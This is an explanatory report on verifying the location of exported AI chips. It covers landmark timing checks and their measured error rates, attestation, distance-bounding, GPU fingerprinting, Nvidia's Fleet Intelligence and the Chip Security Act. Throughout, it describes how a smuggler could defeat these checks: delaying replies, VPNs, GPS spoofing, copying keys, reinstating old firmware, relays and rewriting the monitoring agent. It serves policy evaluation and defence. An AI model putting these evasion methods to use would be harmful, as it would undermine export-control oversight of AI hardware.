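Anyone who controls a chip can delay its replies by holding them back or routing them through another continent, but no one can make a reply arrive sooner than light could make the trip. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one is consistent with almost any location.

Replies can also be slow when nobody is deliberately delaying them. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. It also describes how a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km by passing through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki.

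The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near the landmark or leave its location unconfirmed, but it cannot show that the chip is in China. For exported chips, the verifier also has to insist on a fast reply to a landmark near the registered site. Cho and colleagues used a different rule to check companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which pass customers' traffic through servers elsewhere. These companies may exaggerate how many countries their servers are in. The test accepted a claimed country unless a reply came back too fast for the claim to be true, so a smuggler could pass it by delaying every reply.

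Methods that estimate a chip's position, instead of setting a limit on its distance, can also be manipulated. An owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than to others. IAPS cites a 2010 demonstration that moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that slowing the replies would expose the smuggler, because the chip's possible locations would cover a suspiciously wide area, perhaps the whole world. IAPS is more cautious because it is very hard to tell whether a vague result comes from tampering or from a poor network. The argument is strongest when the verifier knows the chip's normal delay. If a chip has answered in 2 ms every day for a year and now takes 40 ms, its location or connection has changed, and an investigator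 has a reason to ask why. The 40 ms delay is much weaker evidence if the chip has been that slow since installation.

### GPS and internet addresses

A GPS receiver can find its position to within about 3 to 100 metres, far more precisely than timing can. But the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and the signals that reached it. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost about $200, and another in which researchers steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

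A second problem is that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. A roof antenna would help, but the owner would control it and its cable. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using authenticated signals from Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, as a supplement for sites near borders. These signals would be harder to forge, but someone might still record them at a permitted site and replay them elsewhere.

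The other simple method is to look up the chip's IP address, the number that other computers use to reach it, in one of several databases that give a location for each address. Cho and colleagues report that these databases contain many errors, and that operators move some kinds of server so often that researchers would have to recheck their locations every day. A smuggler can also fool the lookup easily. Traffic that passes through a VPN appears to come from the VPN's address, so a server in Shenzhen can look as if it were in Singapore. The lookup takes little effort and might still catch a careless smuggler. In a timed exchange, a VPN makes the chip look further away, because the challenge and the reply both have to travel between the VPN and the real chip, which adds delay.

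### Experiments on ordinary computers

Two experiments on the real internet measured how often timing checks accept false location claims or reject true ones. Both used ordinary computers instead of AI chips.

*CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) presents Client Presence Verification, a method for testing whether a computer is inside a triangle with a trusted server at each corner. The computer forms a smaller triangle with each pair of servers. If the computer is inside the large triangle, the areas of the three smaller triangles add up to the area of the large one. If it is outside, they add up to more. The servers time their connections to the computer and to one another, treat each millisecond as a kilometre, and compare the areas. Congestion that slows the whole region should affect every side of the triangles and so matter less.

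Half the round-trip time would have been a poor measure of the distance between the computer and a server, because messages often travel faster in one direction than in the other. Between two of the servers, about 950 km apart, the typical delay was 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other. So each server sends the computer a signed timestamp, which the computer has to forward immediately to all three servers. This gives the travel time through the computer between each pair of servers, in both directions. The servers keep the faster time for each pair and use the three times to calculate the delay between the computer and each server. For example, if the three times are 7, 8 and 9 ms, the delays are 3, 4 and 5 ms.

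The owner can distort this calculation by delaying messages. If the owner holds some back so that 9 ms becomes 13 ms, the solution changes to 1, 6 and 7 ms, and one of the servers looks closer than it is. But the researchers proved that lengthening these times cannot make a computer outside the triangle appear to be inside it. At least one of the times would have to get shorter, and the owner can't shorten it without a faster connection.

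In April 2013 the researchers tried the method on 80 computers in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a shared research network. They used 34 triangles, the smallest about as big as Maryland and the largest about as big as Spain. The method rejected 13% of the 146 honest claims and accepted about 7% of the 2,301 false ones. Many of the errors involved computers near the edge of a triangle, and when the researchers left out the honest ones close to a side, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%. The method caught 97% of the false claims made from more than 200 km away. This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Malaysia, because the smallest triangle was more than 40 times the size of Singapore.

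In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), Sheng, Sevani and colleagues at the blockchain company Witness Chain had each landmark learn its own conversion from delay to distance. A landmark times messages to computers at known places and records the greatest distance observed for each delay. A delay of 30 ms corresponded to distances from about 400 km to 1,500 km. When a computer claims a location, the landmarks calculate the farthest it could be from there.

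The researchers tested this on 450 U.S. devices in RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. All of the devices claimed their true locations.

| Landmarks | Honest devices placed within 100 km of their claim | Within 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The unsigned proposal cites this experiment as evidence that timing can achieve a precision of about 100 km. The experiment achieved that precision for fewer than half of the devices, even with 450 landmarks.

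Another 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba falsely claimed to be in the continental United States. The landmarks could not place any of them within 1,000 km of its claimed location. Rejecting every device outside that distance would have caught all the false claims, but with 450 landmarks it would also have rejected 5% of the honest devices. A 1,500 km limit would have rejected only 2% of the honest devices but accepted a tenth of the false claims. The researchers also had eight devices in Europe and South America claim to be in the United States. Using a VPN server there made lying harder, raising the possible error from at least 5,000 km to more than 9,000 km in the worst case.

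Tests on real AI chips have so far produced less evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as a success but give no distances or error rates for it. A prototype can show that an H100 is able to sign and answer a landmark's messages, but how often an honest data centre would fail depends on networks in places such as Johor and Jakarta, where neither of the two experiments took place.

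### How often honest chips would fail

Converting delay to distance at the vacuum speed of light is safe against cheating but causes the most false alarms. When Sheng and colleagues replaced their learned conversion with the speed of light in fibre, the share of honest devices within 1,000 km fell from 95% to 67%. The vacuum speed makes every distance 50% longer than the fibre speed does, so the share would fall further.

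An example from IAPS shows why. A company puts a chip in central Tokyo, about 400 km from the nearest landmark, in Osaka. According to public data on real connections, a message takes 4.665 ms to travel between them. At the fibre speed, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message would have taken 24.24 ms and the limit would have been 4,848 km, so the check would not have confirmed the chip's location. At the vacuum speed, however, the limit for the Tokyo chip is 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the check could not confirm the Tokyo chip either.

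IAPS suspects that this would happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. That figure is a rough estimate based on a moderate amount of informal experimenting with connection times, but it shows that the problem is serious. Adding a landmark in Tokyo, which IAPS assumed had none, would solve the problem in this example because the chip could answer much faster.

The unsigned proposal would reduce false alarms by repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the replies are slow every time. This works for congestion, which passes, but not for a roundabout route. Cho and colleagues found that the fastest times between their landmarks hardly changed from one hour to the next, and Sheng and colleagues blame their worst results on poor connections between internet providers. A chip that is where it should be but has a bad route would look suspicious every day, just as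 a smuggled one would.

In the earlier example of a country with 10,000 chips, 200 of them diverted, a 5% error rate would produce 490 false alarms against at most 200 true ones. The false alarms would come in clusters, because all the chips in a building share its connection, and a bad route could flag thousands of chips at once. But one visit could clear the whole building, and the verifier could then treat that building's usual delay as normal. The error rate for data centres may also be lower than 5%. Cho and colleagues point out that many RIPE Atlas devices run on cheap hardware and may have slow connections, while a company that rents out AI chips has good reason to pay for fast ones.

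Distance from the border matters more than any of these corrections. A chip in Singapore can take several times longer to respond than it would over a good connection and still be shown to be outside China. But a chip in Gdansk must respond in less than a millisecond to rule out Russia, so an ordinary delay inside its own data centre could make it fail.

### Where the landmarks go and what they cost

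The speeds in the table above lead to a rough rule for placing landmarks. On the fastest connection that Cho and colleagues measured, a message covers 153 km per millisecond, but the verifier has to allow for 300. A chip will therefore look about twice as far away as it is. To clear it, the landmark has to be at least twice as far from restricted territory as from the chip. Most connections are slower. The one between Tokyo and Osaka managed only about 86 km per millisecond, which makes the ratio three and a half to one. (The same arithmetic bears on how wide a buffer zone around a border must be before anyone can enforce it by timing.)

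IAPS recommends a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from most restricted countries. It would put one in each large city or small region in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. It thinks a few dozen would be enough for the world. The unsigned proposal adds that each landmark should connect directly to the internet providers that the chip owners use, because some cloud companies send traffic over private networks that add delay. Landmarks inside or very near a hostile country would give better measurements but be easier for its government to tamper with.

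AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could achieve good accuracy worldwide. Cho and colleagues tried to find the smallest set that could check 559 VPN servers around the world, starting from 780 RIPE Atlas machines, of which 438 were in Europe and only 18 in Africa. Fourteen machines chosen at random gave the same answer as the full set for 90% of the servers, but random choice needed 180 to reach 97.5%. The best method was to pick 100 at random and then add machines in different places and on different networks, which matched the full set completely with about 250 machines, or 32% of it. These percentages measure agreement with the full set, which could itself be wrong about where a server was.

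These larger numbers are for the harder problem of locating a target that could be anywhere. An owner who registers a chip tells the verifier where to put the landmark. One landmark can serve every site in a city, so the number needed then depends on how many cities have data centres with controlled chips.

Published costs differ by more than the number of landmarks explains.

| Estimate | Setting up | Running |
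|---|---|---|
| IAPS, per server | $1,500 to $3,000 | $2,000 to $6,500 a year |
| IAPS, whole system | Less than $1 million, including several years of running | Included |
| Avellar and Grunewald, whole system | Less than $1 million for the chips' firmware | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |

IAPS calls its per-server cost figures extremely tentative, but they are consistent with its total, since 50 landmarks would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years. Avellar and Grunewald credit their estimate to the same IAPS report, but at its prices their yearly budget would pay for well over 1,000 servers. The difference matters little to whether the system is worth building, because even $12.5 million is less than 0.01% of what Nvidia earned from data-centre products in its last fiscal year. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of investigating chips that fail the location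 check, which could easily be the larger expense.

### Chips that cannot answer

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it is installed, switched on and connected to the network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A reseller could receive 500 chips in Singapore, leave them in their boxes and send them on to Shenzhen without any landmark timing their responses. The verifier would know only that the chips had not yet reported.

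A missing response is still useful if someone has registered the chips and set a deadline for them to answer. IAPS lists chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among the cases regulators should look into. The unsigned proposal would also require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, so that regulators would have a record explaining legitimate silences. But a dishonest owner could give a false explanation, such as that the chips are spares or have broken down.

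A stricter option is to have the chip slow down or stop working if it cannot confirm its location. A smuggler could then no longer keep using a chip by cutting it off from the landmarks. But every false alarm would cut an honest customer's computing power, and a failure in the landmark network could affect many customers at once. The unsigned proposal would allow such restrictions only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. Until then, shipping records or a visit are needed to distinguish a chip in use behind a closed firewall in Shenzhen from one in a Singapore warehouse, because neither responds to the landmarks.

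## Proving which chip answered

A fast reply shows only that some machine near the landmark answered, so the verifier also needs proof that the reply came from the chip the owner registered. Some recent AI chips can supply this proof through attestation, in which a chip signs a message with a key that its owner should not be able to read. So far, attestation has mainly served to protect data. Before sending confidential files to a rented GPU, a customer can check that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

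### What attestation proves

The maker puts a different private key into each chip at the factory. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to produce them. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed record linking the public key to a genuine chip.

In Intel's (2026) instructions for checking Nvidia GPUs, the verifier then sends a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing this number and a set of "measurements", short digital summaries of its firmware that change if anyone alters the firmware. An old report would contain the wrong number, so nobody can reuse one. Intel forwards the report to an Nvidia service, which checks the signature, traces the certificate back to Nvidia, makes sure that Nvidia has not revoked it, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that firmware version.

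Intel's sample result gives each GPU's identification number and model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its debugging functions are off. It has no field for the building the GPU is in, its owner or the program it is running. A smuggled H100 in Shenzhen would pass, because it is a genuine H100 with genuine firmware. The landmark has to establish the GPU's location, and a registry has to link its identification number to an owner. IAPS compares this to mobile phone networks, which check each phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones.

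The procedure also depends on Nvidia. Intel warns that its own service returns an error if Nvidia's service is down. If a regulator relied on the same service, an outage could make compliant chips around the world appear unresponsive at the same time. Intel's service can also check the GPU's report with a locally deployed verifier, but it still gets its reference values and certificate checks from Nvidia.

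### Keeping the signature off the clock

Attestation is far too slow for its response time to show where a chip is. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI work on rented servers, reports that 100 attestations of a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 took an average of 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. The verifier ran on the same server, so these times include no network delay. They cover the evidence from the server's CPU as well as from the GPU.

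In 1.16 seconds, light could travel to a point 174,000 km away and back. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a distance limit that included this time would not rule out any location. Subtracting the average wouldn't help enough, because one standard deviation is 31 ms, or about 4,700 km at the vacuum speed of light, and Shenzhen is only 2,600 km from Singapore. The *EnclaveX* system adds a lighter attestation for its own software that averaged 14.7 ms, but that is still equivalent to 2,200 km, and its times varied widely.

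The signature's slowness matters only during the timed exchange. Checking 10,000 chips one after another at 1.16 seconds each would take a little over three hours. The verifier therefore has to separate the signature from the timed exchange. Stefan Brands and David Chaum showed how to do this in 1993 with a distance-bounding protocol. A version for AI chips could work as follows.

1. The chip attests, and the chip and the landmark agree on a temporary secret. Nobody times this step.
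2. The landmark starts its clock and sends a short random number. The chip combines the number with the secret in one very quick calculation and replies, and the landmark stops the clock. They repeat this several times.
3. The chip signs a record of the whole exchange, and the landmark checks the signature without hurrying.

The timed reply has to depend on the secret. Otherwise a machine near the landmark could send the fast replies while the real chip signed the record from another country. Without the secret, that machine would have to guess, and the chance of guessing a 32-bit reply is about one in four billion. The chip must also keep the secret from its owner. The firmware check matters for location because altered firmware might reveal the secret.

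Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to add the necessary functions through a firmware update. The update would store each chip's key in protected hardware and give that hardware a narrow connection to the rest of the chip for answering landmarks. They rate timing checks as "novel", meaning nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

### Weaknesses and defences

| Weakness | Proposed defence | State of the defence |
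|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the key out of the chip | Storage that the owner cannot read, tamper-resistant casing, or physical fingerprints | Some chips have protected storage, probably too weak against a state. The other two are at the research stage |
| Another machine sends the timed reply | A reply that depends on a secret inside the chip | An established method, but AI chips need new firmware for it |
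| The owner reinstates old, flawed firmware | Checks on the firmware version, and a counter that can only go up | Attestation already checks versions. Compulsory updates are a proposal |
| Someone takes control of a landmark | Several landmarks, and protocols that tolerate some false results | Researchers have built such protocols and tested them on ordinary computers |

Copying a chip's key does the most damage, because another computer can then answer for the chip. A registry might notice if both machines used the same identity, but a smuggled chip need not contact a landmark at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key copying as the main security problem for remote location checks. It judges that existing chips, including the H100, are probably insecure against the most capable states, since they do not seem to have been tested extremely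 rigorously. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) adds that Nvidia did not design these security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which its owner has.

Existing keys may still deter profit-seeking smugglers. Each chip has its own key, so copying one compromises only that chip. A reseller with 750 diverted H100s would have to copy 750 keys without ruining the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and attackers who don't care about discovery. Today's key storage could be good enough against the first group but useless against the last.

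Old firmware is a risk because it may contain a flaw that the maker has since fixed. With attestation, the verifier can reject a chip that reports an old version. But a serious enough flaw might let the owner falsify the report, so the chip should also block downgrades. O'Gara and colleagues describe a closely related safeguard for digital operating licences. Each licence has a higher number than the one before, and the chip stores the latest number and rejects any licence with a lower one. The same kind of counter can block old firmware, provided the owner can't reset the memory that holds it.

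An attacker who controls a landmark could make it report a short time for a distant chip. Using only one landmark for each city is cheap but especially vulnerable, because the verifier accepts a single fast reply as proof. To tolerate one dishonest landmark, the verifier needs fast replies to two, ideally run by different organisations. The extra servers cost little, but an honest chip would need a good connection to both landmarks, so false alarms would rise. O'Gara and colleagues point to the protocol that Sheng and colleagues tested on American devices, which can give a correct result even if an attacker controls some of the landmarks. They also warn that someone could tamper with the measurements used to convert delay into distance. Using the speed of light in a vacuum for the conversion avoids this risk, because it needs no local measurements.

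### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by the slight physical differences that imperfect manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. An attacker cannot copy these differences as they could a key. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used such differences to tell apart GPUs of identical design, by comparing the speeds of the processing units within each GPU, to show that websites could track visitors.

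Tee and Happel fingerprint a GPU by making its groups of processors (132 in an H200) race. Their program makes one thread (a single sequence of instructions) from each group try to read a shared counter and add one to it. The value a thread reads shows its place in the race, and the list of values from many rounds forms the fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which thread from each group takes part and how long it waits before starting. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner can't resend an old answer. The researchers developed the program by trial and error, without understanding in detail why one group beats another.

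They rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs as the reference and used the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference, and this identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of the two check runs, it was right every time.

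"Up to 100%" means that, with two tries, the program always picked the right GPU out of 24. This is a strong result, since random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 98.5% to 100%, so the error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 misidentified chips in a country with 10,000.

Identifying one chip among many also gets harder as the number of chips grows. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that any given other chip looks more like the registered record than the right chip does. With 24 chips, the error rate would be only about 0.2%, which a test of this size could easily miss. With 10,000 chips, it would be 63%, making fingerprints nearly useless for identifying a seized chip with no label. This matters much less in a location check, because the verifier knows which chip should answer and compares the reply with that chip's record alone.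 The verifier still needs a pass mark, and Tee and Happel do not set one. They found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a strict pass mark would reject some genuine chips, while a loose one might accept a substitute.

A fingerprint also has to last, because the maker would register each chip before selling it, and the chip might answer its first challenge months later in another country. Tee and Happel have not tested whether fingerprints survive transport, power cuts, temperature changes or years of use. If the pattern drifts with age, repeating the check won't correct the error, because every run will be wrong in the same way.

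Registration takes time too. Each seed should be used only once, so a chip that answers one challenge a day for five years needs about 1,825 registered fingerprints. At eight runs each, that is almost 12 hours of computing per chip before sale. The researchers suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones would still have to worry about new ones. But the maker would need records for those programs too, so it would have to run them before shipping the chips or get the chips back.

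The hardest requirement is speed. In the timed version of the proposal, the exchange with the landmark includes the whole 2.9-second run. The minimum round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen is 17 ms, or 0.6% of that time. If the run time varies by 0.6%, or an owner finds a way to finish the program that much faster, the check cannot distinguish the two cities. Running the fingerprint outside the timed exchange would not work as it does for a signature. A chip can sign a record of the exchange afterwards, but a fingerprint shows only that the chip ran the program, not that it sent the fast replies. The method's security also depends on nobody being able to predict a chip's answers without the chip, and the researchers say that testing this would take repeated attempts to break it.

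*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program for customers who rent GPUs without built-in attestation. The program measures how long each group of processors takes to reach different parts of the memory. On a consumer GPU running at full load for six hours, the resulting map hardly changed, which is better evidence of stability than Tee and Happel have. But the tests included only five rented GPUs, all of different models. The program told two of them apart perfectly, which does not show that it could distinguish two GPUs of the same model, such as two H200s. It may be more useful for exposing a provider that bills for one model and supplies another, because the maps of a V100, an H200 and a B200 have clearly different structures.

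They also timed messages to the B200's host computer from 168 devices and placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The fingerprint doesn't rule out a relay, although they argue that it does because another machine could not reproduce the map. The devices timed a network port on the host, while the memory map came from a separate measurement on the GPU. Storing both in one certificate prevents later changes to the records, but it doesn't prove that the GPU was in the same place as the port. The method suits a customer checking a provider that cooperates, and Alpay and Alpay call the makers' attestation stronger wherever a chip supports it.

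### Hardware that enforces the rules itself

A more ambitious idea is to protect the key physically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists related proposals, including adding small chips that monitor the traffic between a processor and its memory.

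Protecting the key this way would make timing checks much more trustworthy. The checks could also reveal less about the device's location, because the device could time its own exchanges with the landmarks and report only that it was in a permitted area, or stop working if it couldn't confirm this. It could also refuse to run unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months, say, which would limit how long attackers could exploit a known flaw.

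No such device is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing a version engineers could add to existing chips would take one to two years, and producing and fitting it would take about another year. A new generation of AI chips with better security built in would take at least two years. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems might rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras. Adding the device to chips already in use requires physical access, so someone has to find those chips first.

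According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a chip's location might stop mattering once the hardware is trustworthy enough, because a regulator could control what the chip does wherever it is. O'Gara and colleagues describe digital licences that could do this. Each licence would allow one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip would slow down or stop until its operator obtained another. The chip can check a licence without an internet connection, so this would work on the silent chips that landmarks cannot reach. Thieves who took a chip with a month's work left on its licence could use it for a month.

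This argument works for rules about computation, such as a ban on training a model above a certain size, but less well for rules about place. If a company in Johor secretly moved its chips to Shenzhen and kept applying for licences under its own name, the regulator would have no reason to refuse unless it had separate evidence of the move. A guarantee processor also could not work out who owns the tenant using the chip, and the American rule on remote access depends on that ownership. To drop location checks, a government would have to change both what it regulates and how it enforces the rules.

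Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a chip searching for software flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. They doubt that anyone could justify fully trusting a new device before it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a registry of who owns the devices and where they are.

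## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Devices of that kind are years away, but Nvidia already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs through a free service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia introduced the service as an optional maintenance tool, but in November 2026 it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it to show where their chips are. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips.

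### What Fleet Intelligence collects

As Nvidia described the service when it became generally available in May 2026, the owner installs a small program, called the agent, on each server, and the agent reports to an Nvidia cloud service. The agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and error counts, the state of the links between them, and their driver and firmware versions. The cloud service turns these readings into an inventory on a dashboard and warns the owner about faults. The agent can't change any settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends, but Nvidia runs the cloud service that interprets the readings.

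The service also checks GPUs by attestation once a day or whenever the owner asks. This works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without attesting it. The even older A100 is not on the list of supported chips. *EnclaveX* attested an H200 in a different system, so the limit on Hopper seems to come from the service, not the chip.

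Smugglers have moved some of the older chips. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found A100s and H100s on trade routes through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. For an H100, Nvidia has to rely on software running on a server the owner controls. An owner who had secretly resold eight H100s could try to rewrite the agent, whose code is public, so that it kept reporting all eight.

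### What Nvidia has disclosed about location

Nvidia has said little about how the service establishes where a GPU is. Its May description mentions "compute zones", groups of servers that the owner has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. These sound like labels the owner supplies, and Nvidia did not explain whether anyone checks them. Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates location from the GPU's readings and from network delay. *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*, in Location Business News, reports that Nvidia described a similar method, which uses network readings and system configuration data but no GPS. Neither report gives the positions of any landmark servers, the speed used to convert delay into distance, or an error rate.

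Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how hard the service is to fool. A VPN would defeat a simple lookup of the agent's internet address, and a relay might defeat a timing check unless the reply depends on a secret inside the GPU. The daily attestation does not help verify location, because a Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen would pass it too.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports, citing another outlet, that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the timing method in general is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but nobody has published a test showing that Fleet Intelligence achieves it.

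### From an option to a condition of sale

In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as an opt-in way for data centres to keep more of their GPUs running. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported that Nvidia also stressed that the service contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (functions that let someone disable a chip remotely) or back doors (hidden ways into a chip). At the general release five months later, Nvidia was still promoting efficiency and reliability, and it presented location mainly as a way to sort the inventory.

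Bloomberg then reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware, which relayed the report, explains that partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and it was unclear whether existing partners also had to enrol. Elsewhere the service remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used it.

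On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and apply the November rule on remote access worldwide. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters saw the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

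Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or which chips it covers, as Voltgrid News notes. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties for operators that refuse. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to them, which would hurt a neocloud that needs new chips every year but have very little effect on a company that had already bought everything it wanted.

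The requirement also leaves out many buyers because it applies only to non-US neoclouds. It doesn't cover an American-owned cloud company with a data centre in Johor, or a university or manufacturer that runs its own servers. C4ADS found that chips had reached China through research projects and shell companies, among other routes. A shell company that poses as an ordinary business would have no duty to install the agent.

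### How much 100,000 GPUs is

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure no outsider has checked. Nvidia's own cloud alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company has not published how many GPUs it has sold in total, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact share covered, but its revenue gives a rough upper limit. Even at $100,000 per GPU, a high estimate, its $193.7 billion of data-centre sales in the last fiscal year would represent about 1.9 million GPUs. The service would then cover about 5% of that year's sales, and a smaller share of all the chips in use.

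The share among chips belonging to non-US neoclouds could be higher, since they own only some of the total, but Nvidia has not published that figure either. Nor has it said how many of the 100,000 are Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPUs that can attest.

A recent case shows why enrolment matters more than the number of chips that support attestation. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a Bloomberg report of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Blackwell GPUs support attestation, but nobody in Shanghai had a reason to install the agent. Nvidia could have noticed that the servers had stopped reporting only if the Malaysian customer had enrolled them first, because otherwise the service would have had no earlier record of them.

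### Checks by the owner, the maker and the government

Under Fleet Intelligence, the owner installs the agent, Nvidia runs the service, and BIS audits the result. Each has different powers and different reasons it might miss a problem.

| Who checks | What they can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Its own racks and server logs | It may be the one diverting the chips |
| Maker | Its own sales, reports from enrolled servers, and sites it can visit | It earns money from the customers it checks and cannot force its way in |
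| Government | Licence files and whatever it can order companies to hand over | Few staff, and limited powers abroad |

An owner's check works well when the owner is honest. For example, it can reveal that an employee has stolen a server or that a supplier delivered the wrong chips. If the owner is the suspect, investigators can rely only on the parts of the check that the owner cannot falsify, such as a signature made inside the GPU.

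Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, show the limits of a chipmaker's own checks. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang had said Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But a count is hard to rely on if the customer can choose which shipments the inspectors see.

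Huang also admitted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, and he blamed "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia has little direct control over a reseller three sales down the chain, but it may still know more about who buys its chips than the governments concerned. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs.

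A government can compel companies under its jurisdiction to answer and punish them for lying. According to Nvidia's announcement, BIS would see the location records when it audits a customer. Nvidia has not said whether it will tell BIS if an enrolled server disappears between audits.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these voluntary arrangements into legal duties. The House version of July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows how it would work, although Congress may have changed details such as the deadlines since then. It covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and leaves out products that are not marketed for AI data centres. It sets this timetable:

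- Within one year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require location verification for a covered product before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
- By the same deadline, the Secretary must require holders of export licences or other authorisations to report promptly any credible information that a product is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. Faking a location counts as tampering.
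- Also within a year, the Secretary must report to Congress on whether better mechanisms are available.
- Within two years of completing the assessment behind that report, the Secretary must require any improved mechanisms that he or she judges appropriate.

If the president signed a bill with these deadlines in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and any improved mechanisms by about December 2029.

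The draft allows on-site audits or inventories, certification by American companies, and timing checks with a trusted landmark server. The Secretary may also accept other mechanisms that show a chip's location with "significant confidence". An American cloud company could therefore comply without new technology by regularly certifying that it can account for all its chips, provided the Secretary is satisfied that it keeps secure control of them.

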